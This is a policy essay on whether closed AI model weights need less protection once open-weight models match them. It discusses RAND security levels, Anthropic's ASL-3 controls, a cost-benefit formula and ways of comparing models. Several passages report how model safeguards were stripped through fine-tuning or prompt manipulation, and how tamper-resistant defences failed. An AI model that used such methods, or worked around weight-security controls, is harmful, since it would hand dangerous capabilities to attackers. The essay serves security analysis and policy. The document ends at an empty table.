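# Should Security for AI Model Weights Relax When Open-Weight Models Have the Same Capabilities?

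## Model weights, theft and security levels

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and they end up holding nearly everything the model has learned. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable hardware can run or alter the model.

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Others keep the weights on their own servers or a hosting company's, and let users reach the model only through a website or programming interface. These are closed-weight models. Weight security means the measures that protect a closed model's weights against theft, leaks and secret tampering. Several developers have published policies that require stronger protection as their models gain dangerous abilities.

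### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, makes the standard case for guarding the file that holds a model's weights. Training a leading model takes vast computing power, data and expertise, and the weights are the product of all that spending. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the file anyway.

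A developer that runs a model as a service can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy on someone else's machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, compares stolen weights with stolen research know-how. Know-how can improve many generations of models, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Stolen weights give the thief one model's abilities immediately, without any need for research.

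Theft of model weights can't be undone, because the developer can't recall a copy from hardware it doesn't control. The developer may not notice the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

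Open release is as irreversible as theft but differs in other ways. The developer chooses when to release the model and can test it with release in mind, and everyone gets the file at once, including people who work on defences. A thief may keep the copy private, so that one group has the model without the rest of the world knowing. RAND leaves released models out of its analysis, reasoning that guarding particular copies of a public file has no value. That is hard to dispute for copies of the released model itself, but a closed model that merely matches a public one is a different file and may have abilities the public model lacks.

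### RAND's attackers and levels

Because the security needed depends on the attacker, RAND first sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by staff, time, money and existing access. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop attackers in the category with the same number. The dollar figures in the table are budgets for a single operation.

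| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their assumed means | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
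| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use, isolated storage |
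| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

The levels are cumulative, but RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the others. It says systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system could only "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The gap between the last two rows is also wider than it looks, because the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states prioritize.

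To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at weights, from exploiting known software flaws and bribery to armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then put each measure against a method into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method. Eight methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker categories but within reach of states, which is why SL4 and SL5 contain measures that an ordinary company would not consider. Strong protection against one method does not make up for weak protection against another. Excellent software security does little if an employee takes a bribe or someone has forgotten a copy on a less protected server.

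The security levels rest on expert judgement. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top two levels ranged from the opinion that SL3 measures would stop everybody to the opinion that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. "SL4" is a reasonable shorthand for a degree of protection, but nobody has shown that a system with all the SL4 measures would keep a state agency out.

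RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The main obstacle is that commercial models have to be available to customers over the internet, and RAND saw no feasible way to use the products then on sale to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

Developers do not publish their security levels, so it is hard to establish where they stand now. In *Security*, a talk of May 2025 on data centres and model weights, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps some SL4 measures at the most advanced. That is one person's guess, and it is well over a year old. Work on the top level, SL5, has become more concrete. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, calls for a national effort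 to reach it and warns of both state hackers and weaker attackers whom AI models will increasingly help. If he is right about the weaker attackers, a fixed set of measures will protect less over time.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a detailed standard, drafted for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they acknowledge gaps. For instance, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their memory protection, and the makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement.

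### The ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers the best-documented example of a security requirement in use. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Each level has a deployment standard, which covers misuse of the model through the company's service, and a security standard, which covers theft and tampering. The ASL-3 security standard requires the company to be "highly protected" against non-state attackers who try to steal weights. The lower ASL-2 standard aims only to protect against most opportunistic attackers.

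Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights and software that lets only approved programs run on staff computers. One control that the company singled out as more specific to AI limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. This works because leading models can take up terabytes, while their written answers are tiny by comparison. Moving one terabyte through a channel capped at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days, which would give defenders time to notice the theft even if the attacker had broken through every other control.

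Anthropic described other parts of the approach in non-binding plans it published in October 2024. The company intended to divide its systems into compartments by type of asset, so that a break-in at one point would not expose everything. Staff would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval before accessing weights, and their access would be temporary, with the fewest permissions the task needed. Anthropic also planned to use fake model weights as bait for intruders. When it activated the standard, it said that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

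Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard that month. According to the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025 and amended a footnote about which attackers the standard covers. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a foreign government and are highly skilled attackers. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders with no state behind them.

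Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may be minor in the number of people affected, since less sophisticated insiders stay within the standard's scope and the company had planned an insider-threat programme. But it means that ASL-3 is not equivalent to RAND's SL3, which covers a skilled engineer who steals the weights, while Anthropic's amended standard does not. RAND built SL3 around insiders as much as criminal gangs, and its example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. Its experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

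### What the protection costs

RAND puts dollar figures on the attackers' budgets but describes the defenders' costs mostly in words. The first two levels are cheap and consist of good standard practice, much of which a company with valuable trade secrets would want anyway. At SL3 the developer must also hire an elite outside team to attack its systems, and give the team substantial funding and access to its designs and code. At SL4 it needs security staff who can discover unknown software flaws themselves and who have the authority to overrule colleagues. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

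Experts disagreed about security measures that could slow research. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and thought they could be used without hampering legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm that work. As a partial solution, RAND proposes giving researchers restricted interfaces to the weights, so that many people can work with a model but few can copy it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar dispute when they asked experts about protecting research know-how. Most accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the need justified the expense in a particular company.

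SL5 would also restrict where and how developers train their models. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts the weights in "enclaves", isolated parts of a network that is cut off from the outside world. Each enclave must sit within a single facility, built to rules adapted from those for American intelligence agencies' secure rooms, and may run only tested and signed code. Any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the data limit must use encrypted physical media. Developers that spread one training run across several sites might have to stop doing so, or find a workaround such as carrying drives between buildings every day to synchronize the parts of the run, which Thiergart and colleagues consider speculative. Developers also cannot add these measures quickly, since RAND thought the most advanced ones might take around five years to develop and deploy.

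A lower requirement would thus save a developer little at SL1 or SL2 and a great deal at SL4 or SL5.

### From threshold to requirement

Developers apply the expensive levels only to some models. Under policies like Anthropic's, a stronger standard applies once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer has specified in advance. Anthropic sets its thresholds where existing safeguards would leave meaningfully more risk. In the 2025 version of its policy, which it has since rewritten, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needs both the ASL-3 security standard and the ASL-3 deployment standard. Anthropic's reason is that many more people could then cause such harm,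 with no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company needs only the security standard, which protects the weights.

Anthropic first does a quick check of whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing. A model qualifies if it shows a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or if six months of further training and other improvements have accumulated. Anthropic then tests whether the qualifying model is likely to reach a threshold. If the company cannot show that the model falls short, it treats the threshold as crossed, applies the ASL-3 safeguards and checks whether the model also needs ASL-4.

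All of this concerns the developer's own model, but other developers' models keep improving too. RAND lists the availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere as one consideration in choosing a security level, but doesn't say how much it should count.

Suppose a closed model has crossed a threshold, and its developer protects the weights at the level the policy requires. Some months later, another company publishes an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability, and anyone can download it. Should the developer still have to protect its own weights as strongly as before?

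## The argument for relaxing security once a capability is public

The argument for letting the developer relax has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The security requirement exists to keep a dangerous capability away from attackers.
2. Attackers can already download an open-weight model with that capability.
3. Stealing the closed model would therefore add little harm.
4. Strong security is costly.
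5. So the requirement should fall.

Premise 1 is about the purpose of a security requirement, so testing a model can't confirm or refute it. The premise fits Anthropic's weapons threshold well. The worry Anthropic states for that threshold is that many more people could cause mass harm, and once an open-weight model offers the same help, those people have it whether or not anyone steals Claude. The premise fits the research-automation threshold less well, because the worry there is presumably less about amateurs than about rival organisations with enough computers to run many copies. A requirement can also have several purposes. If one is to prepare a developer for its next model, that purpose still applies when the current model has an open equivalent.

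Premises 2 and 4 are empirical. To check premise 2, someone has to choose a specific open-weight model, test it on the dangerous task and judge whether it is close enough to count as equivalent. Premise 4 is probably the least disputed, at least for RAND's upper levels. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, also calls strong security costly, and points out that all the companies' safety policies explicitly allow them to abandon their current plans. Developers may therefore drop expensive security even without a good argument for doing so.

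Premise 3 is partly an empirical claim, not only a deduction from premise 2, because two models can pass the same test of a dangerous capability while one is still more useful to an attacker. "Little harm" also needs to be quantified, because a small addition to a very large harm may be worth preventing.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated judgement that a requirement should be no stricter than the harm it prevents can justify. Most people who set security budgets reason this way, but one could hold that a company that builds something dangerous has a duty to secure it, whatever anyone else has published. Even if the judgement is accepted, the argument supports dropping only the measures that no longer prevent enough harm to justify their cost, which would rarely include the cheap ones at SL1 and SL2.

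### The formula

The argument becomes easier to check as a formula:

**benefit of extra security = (probability of theft without it − probability of theft with it) × (harm the stolen model enables − harm the best open-weight model enables)**

The first bracket is how much the extra security reduces the chance of theft. The second is how much harm the theft would add to what attackers could already do with models they can download. If the open-weight model is more dangerous than the stolen one, the second bracket is zero rather than negative, because a thief who already has the more dangerous model gains nothing from the other.

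All the numbers in this example are invented, and harm and cost are in the same arbitrary units. The probability of theft is 0.10 without the extra security and 0.02 with it, so the first bracket is 0.08. The stolen model would enable 100 units of harm, and the security costs 3 units.

| Harm the best open-weight model enables (invented) | Second bracket | Benefit of extra security | Worth a cost of 3? |
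|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no open equivalent) | 100 | 8 | Yes |
| 62.5 | 37.5 | 3 | Break-even |
| 95 | 5 | 0.4 | No |

With no open equivalent, the security is worth more than twice its cost. Once an open-weight model reaches 95, the same measures stop the same share of thefts, but their benefit is one-twentieth as large. Dividing the cost by the first bracket gives a break-even point of 3 / 0.08 = 37.5. Under these assumptions, the developer should relax security once the gap in harm falls below 37.5 units.

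The size of the potential harm matters as much as how close the two models are. If both harms were ten times larger, the stolen model would enable 1,000 units and the open one 950. The open model would still be at 95% of the closed one, but the benefit of security would be 0.08 × 50 = 4, making it worth buying again. For capabilities that could kill very large numbers of people, the existence of a nearly equal open model is therefore not enough alone to justify relaxing security.

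The harm figures also differ from test scores. A model that answers 95% of the questions on a biology test might enable nearly all of the harm, or very little of it if the remaining 5% cover the step at which most attackers fail.

An open equivalent may also change the first bracket, because fewer people will bother to steal a model when they can download a similar one for free. If that halved both probabilities, to 0.05 and 0.01, the benefit in the bottom row would fall again, from 0.4 to 0.2. This helps the case for relaxing security, though attackers who want the closed model for some other reason would keep trying.

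The burden of security should be measured by what the developer would save by relaxing it, which may be much less than what the developer spent on building the protection. Ending a two-person approval rule saves researchers time, but the developer can't recover the money it has already spent building a secure facility.

The formula counts only the harm from misuse of this one model with its current capabilities. It omits any capabilities the stolen model has beyond those already public, the value of security as preparation for later models, and the effects of theft on competition between developers and between states.

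### Comparing the models without their safeguards

Both harm figures have to describe models without safeguards. A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's filters and account monitoring. The model will still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. The same is true of someone who downloads an open-weight model.

Getting this wrong can tip the result either way. Suppose a tester scores the open-weight model with its refusals intact and puts the harm at 10 instead of 95. The benefit of extra security then appears to be 0.08 × 90 = 7.2, and the developer keeps paying for protection that is really worth 0.4. Or suppose there is no open equivalent, but the tester scores the closed model with its filters switched on and gets 20 instead of 100. The benefit appears to be 1.6, less than the cost, and the developer drops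 protection that is worth 8. (These numbers are invented too.)

Removing refusals from open-weight models takes little time or skill. The Financial Times tested this in May 2026 with Alice, an AI security company, and The Irish Times also ran the article, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Using free software and no specialist hardware, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to discuss. The software's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that this was a known challenge for all open models and that it tests its own rigorously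 before launch.

Many attackers would not need to alter a model themselves. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models altered in this way, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives a later count of more than 8,000. Many of these are presumably variants of the same few originals, so the totals are a better measure of how easy such models are to get than of how much their capabilities vary.

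Published refusal scores are a poor guide to what open-weight models will do once their safeguards are removed. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, put 627 requests that an attacker might make to 134 models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, open-weight and closed-weight models got similar safety scores as long as their safeguards were in place. One small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 with its safeguards removed. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that all 13 models tested without safeguards failed. The test checked only whether a model provided what the user asked for, so it doesn't show whether anyone could carry out an attack with the answers.

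A model stripped of its safeguards is only useful to an attacker if it stays capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the safeguards from 21 open-weight models and looked for results in which a model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They found one for every model, including five with added defences against tampering. Each model's most harmful result scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how fully and convincingly it answers harmful requests. Without the limit on lost ability, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%, which would leave an attacker with a model that answers harmful requests but is not very helpful.

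The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, which announced these results, overstates how advanced the models are by calling them "leading". The main test covered models with at most 8 billion weights, and the best open-weight models are far larger. Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two models with 32 and 70 billion weights and found them about as easy to alter. Some evidence about more capable models comes from a different method, which manipulates a model's instructions without altering its weights. The security company Mindgard used this method to get Kimi 2.6, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to produce dangerous material on bombs and chemical weapons after about a week's work, CBS News reported.

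A stolen closed model's safeguards would probably be no harder to remove than an open-weight model's. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make removing them onerous. They also note that further training can add harmful capabilities to an open-weight model. The formula should therefore use the harm that a competent attacker could do with the public model after modifying it, which may be more than the model would allow on its release date.

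The partial exception is a model that never learned the dangerous material. A developer can filter such material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to uncover. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint research in which filtering could be over ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but also one that found it ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Where filtering works, an open-weight model could match a closed one on general tests but be much less capable on weapons-related tasks. Premise 2 would then be false for the capability that triggered the requirement.

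A fair comparison therefore requires trying hard to draw out each model's most dangerous capabilities, then testing the models on the dangerous task itself. OpenAI did something close to this in its August 2025 paper, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then compared it with other open and closed models. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" level of biological risk in the company's safety policy. OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, but a developer that wanted to relax its security could run the same kind of test on someone else's open-weight model.

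### Marginal risk and the debate over open release

The idea of subtracting what attackers already have comes from an older dispute about whether developers should publish weights at all. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models or existing technology such as web search, which they called the marginal risk. Some of the same researchers had proposed this comparison in an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

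Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for analysing how much risk open models add. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then assesses the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The remaining steps are to examine the evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. For example, a language model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but this adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

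Their own preliminary findings differed by type of misuse. They judged the marginal risk high for fake sexual images of real people and low for automated searches for software flaws. The second finding is out of date, at least as a guide to what AI can do. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, as The Irish Times noted. A marginal-risk estimate applies to particular models at a particular date and needs redoing when either side of the comparison changes.

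The US government took up the approach in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government track how long open models take to match the capabilities of leading closed ones.

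A background chapter of NTIA's *AI Model Weights* counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, exceed the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and come from future open models "over and above" those already released. NTIA also warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

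NTIA's third condition is nearly the same as the second bracketed term in the formula. The rest of the reasoning needs more adjustment to apply to security, because both works are about publishing weights, not guarding them.

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access, so an analysis of a release can start with the harm. Security only changes the probability that someone gets access, and the first bracket of the formula accounts for that change. If extra measures would hardly slow the likely thief, they are not worth their cost, whether or not an equivalent open model exists.

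The baseline for comparison also has to change. In the release debate, analysts compare an open model with what is already available, including closed models. Here the closed model is the one at risk, so the baseline is open-weight models and whatever else attackers can use. That might include the closed model's own public service, since people sometimes get past its filters. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe simply because they are closed. Their warning applies here too, because the more an attacker can extract through the public service, the less a theft adds.

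The biggest difference between publishing a model and relaxing its security is what society gets in return for the risk. Kapoor and colleagues list real benefits of open models, including scientific research, competition and outside scrutiny, which might justify a modest marginal risk. Theft brings hardly any of these benefits, particularly if the thief keeps the copy private. Relaxed security offers only lower costs and faster work for the developer, and perhaps cheaper or better products for its customers. So even if the marginal risk is small enough to justify publishing a model, it may still be too large to justify guarding one poorly.

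The likely attackers also differ. Everyone can get a public model, including people with few skills. Anyone who can steal weights from a company with SL3 protection is already unusually capable, and might gain more from a small advantage than an ordinary downloader would. Averaging over all possible misusers therefore suits the debate about releasing models but could be misleading about theft.

The irreversibility of open release favours relaxing security, because once premise 2 is true of a given capability, it stays true. A developer that relaxes security because an open equivalent exists does not have to worry that the equivalent will disappear, although there is still a risk of having misjudged it.

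### Who has made the argument about weight security?

Few writers seem to have made this argument about weight security. RAND comes close when it briefly mentions comparable capabilities elsewhere. Most sceptics of weight security give other reasons for their position.

Some doubt that the protection can work. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Muffett rejects RAND's claim that protecting weights will become more important as models improve. He expects it to become less important, and compares it to failed attempts to control Unix source code, the spread of cryptography, and the copying of music and films. His argument implies that the first bracket in the formula is small over the long run. It would apply even to a model with no open equivalent.

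In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage describes others who believe that AI companies can't keep out sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He finds this view reasonable because attackers have many ways in, but argues that theft is sometimes worth preventing and that weights in particular are a good thing to protect. This dispute is about premise 4 and the first bracket, and again it doesn't depend on which models are publicly available.

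A third group worries about effects on competition, which the formula leaves out. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a forum post, suggests that secure weights make it more valuable to win a race to advanced AI, because the loser can't steal the winner's model. The post presents this as a possible effect and does not claim that security is harmful overall. Jordan raises a similar doubt in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, reasoning that if anyone could easily steal any trained model, few would invest much in training one, because it would bring no profit or military advantage.

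## What counts as an equivalent open-weight model

Premise 2 says that attackers can already download an open-weight model with the dangerous capability. To check it, someone has to decide when two models count as equivalent, which could mean at least four things:

1. Overall equivalence: the models get the same score on a broad mix of tests, most of which have nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks.
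2. Domain equivalence: the models are equally good at the dangerous task that triggered the security requirement.
3. Equivalence after modification: the models are equally good at that task once an attacker has trained them further and connected them to suitable software tools.
4. Practical equivalence: the likely attackers would get equally far with either model, given their hardware, money and skill.

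The formula for the benefit of extra security compares harms, so it requires practical equivalence, the hardest kind to establish. Most published comparisons report the easiest kind, which is overall equivalence. Anyone writing a company policy or law about open equivalents has to choose between the two.

### Overall scores and dangerous abilities

Testers and developers disagree even about overall scores. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its developer, Z.ai, had placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two recent closed models. But on CAISI's own private software test, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

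The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports a similar dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek put it roughly level with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while the US agency put it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. The Decoder suspects the agency of a political agenda, so its assessment may not be neutral either. Still, a company that wants to relax its security would have a reason to accept an open-weight developer's own claims, so a rule should probably require independent tests.

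A model's overall score also doesn't measure how dangerous it is in a particular domain. For biology, the most direct evidence comes from RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology. Her team tested a few open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the most advanced, or frontier, models. That supports premise 2, though "comparable" models could still differ in ways that matter when the potential harm is very large. Guerra adds that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack, and that the whole path is very hard to test.

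CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results show that GLM-5.2 is less guarded than those models, but they do not show whether it knows more or less biology.

In cybersecurity, whether an open-weight model matches closed models depends on which skill the test measures. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at cybersecurity investigation and discovering vulnerabilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, based partly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Both findings may be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills.

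### What an attacker can make of a model

The UK AI Security Institute considers it crucial to test an open-weight model for the worst case, after hostile retraining, before its release.

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss was a test of this kind. The deliberately altered version of gpt-oss still fell short of o3, a model from April 2025, so the release of gpt-oss gave OpenAI no reason to guard o3 less.

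Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The larger version of gpt-oss scores 140.8 on it and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 without any harmful training. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what attackers could do with today's open-weight models.

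Few developers test their open-weight models thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four practices for evaluating open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Testers also can't assume that a model lacks an ability because its developer filtered the relevant material out of the training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports that modest further training of an open-weight biology model brought back abilities that filtering was meant to remove.

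A thief can retrain a stolen model too, so a tester who modifies only the open-weight model will make the two look closer in capability than they are.

Practical equivalence also depends on hardware. Moonshot puts a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Even at one byte per parameter, the file would take up about three terabytes, and running it would require a group of data-centre chips, which only some attackers can rent. If a closed model is much smaller, someone with modest hardware could run the stolen file but not its supposed open equivalent.

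Open-weight models are often cheaper to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) compared the cost of long simulated cyberattacks. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, which might partly make up for the DeepSeek model's lower ability. But failed attempts on a real network could alert the defenders, and someone who stole the Opus weights would pay for hardware rather than the developer's advertised price.

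The importance of a capability gap between two models may depend on the skill of the people using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology on which recent models scored 55% to 61% on their own, while biology novices using models scored 28%. The article also covers a trial in which 153 people with minimal experience attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those who had AI help completed the core tasks, against five in a control group that had only the internet. The researchers published the trial in February 2026, and newer models may help more. But if novices can't turn a model's knowledge into results, giving them a model with higher test scores may add little to the harm they do, while a skilled team that can steal weights might benefit from the better model.

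### When each model is better at something

An overall score ranks models from weakest to strongest. But when models are compared on several abilities separately, one ranks above another only if it is at least as good at all of them, and in many pairs each model is better than the other at something.

Which of two models is stronger can depend on the capability tested. In CAISI's results for two closed models, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking challenges and Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%, but Opus 4.8 was better at fixing problems in real software, by 87.1% to 81.0%. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. An average of all these tests would make GLM-5.2 look much closer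 to Opus 4.8 at developing attacks than it is.

Developers can also create this unevenness on purpose. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model's general coding skills. On the company's own cyber test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and the filtered model still beat its predecessor. But a developer whose closed model matched K3.1 Pro overall could not assume that the two were equally good at hacking.

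Suppose a closed model is worse than the best open-weight model at chemistry and biology but better at cyber. The figures below are invented. As before, they assume that the extra security reduces the probability of theft by 0.08 and costs 3 units.

| Meaning of equivalence | Harm from closed model (chemistry and biology / cyber) | Harm from open-weight model (same order) | Harm that theft adds | Benefit of extra security | Worth a cost of 3? |
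|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 100 in total | 90 in total | 10 | 0.8 | No |
| Domain | 50 / 50 | 80 / 10 | 40 | 3.2 | Yes |
| After modification | 50 / 55 | 80 / 20 | 35 | 2.8 | No |
| Practical | 50 / 55 | 45 / 10 | 50 | 4.0 | Yes |

The top row wrongly offsets the open-weight model's weakness in cyber with its lead in biology. A thief who has both models can use each for what it does best, so the theft adds nothing in chemistry and biology but adds 40 units in cyber.

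In the third row, further training and hacking tools help the open-weight model more than the stolen one, so the developer can relax security. In the last row, the likely thieves are assumed to lack the hardware to run the best open-weight model and have to use a smaller one, so the stolen model adds to their capabilities in both domains. The verdict changes in every row because these figures are close to break-even. If the stolen model had a large enough lead in cyber, the developer would have to keep the security on every reading except perhaps the overall one.

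Security policies based on capability thresholds complicate the case where an open-weight model matches a closed model on weapons but not on cyber. If the closed model has crossed thresholds in both domains, the open-weight model removes the reason for the weapons requirement but not for the cyber requirement. Both capabilities are in the same file, so its protection must still meet the cyber requirement. If the policy has a threshold for weapons but none for cyber, the formal reason for the security disappears, even though a thief would gain a better hacking tool.

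An attacker can also download several open-weight models and use each for what it does best. A fair comparison therefore sets the closed model against all the open-weight models together, which makes equivalence somewhat easier to reach than if the closed model were compared with any single one.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Older estimates varied widely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Several groups have since measured the lag with newer models, including Epoch AI, whose overview page, *Open-weight models*, dates its main estimate to May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate for cyber, using a version of Epoch's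 index limited to cyber tests.

| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
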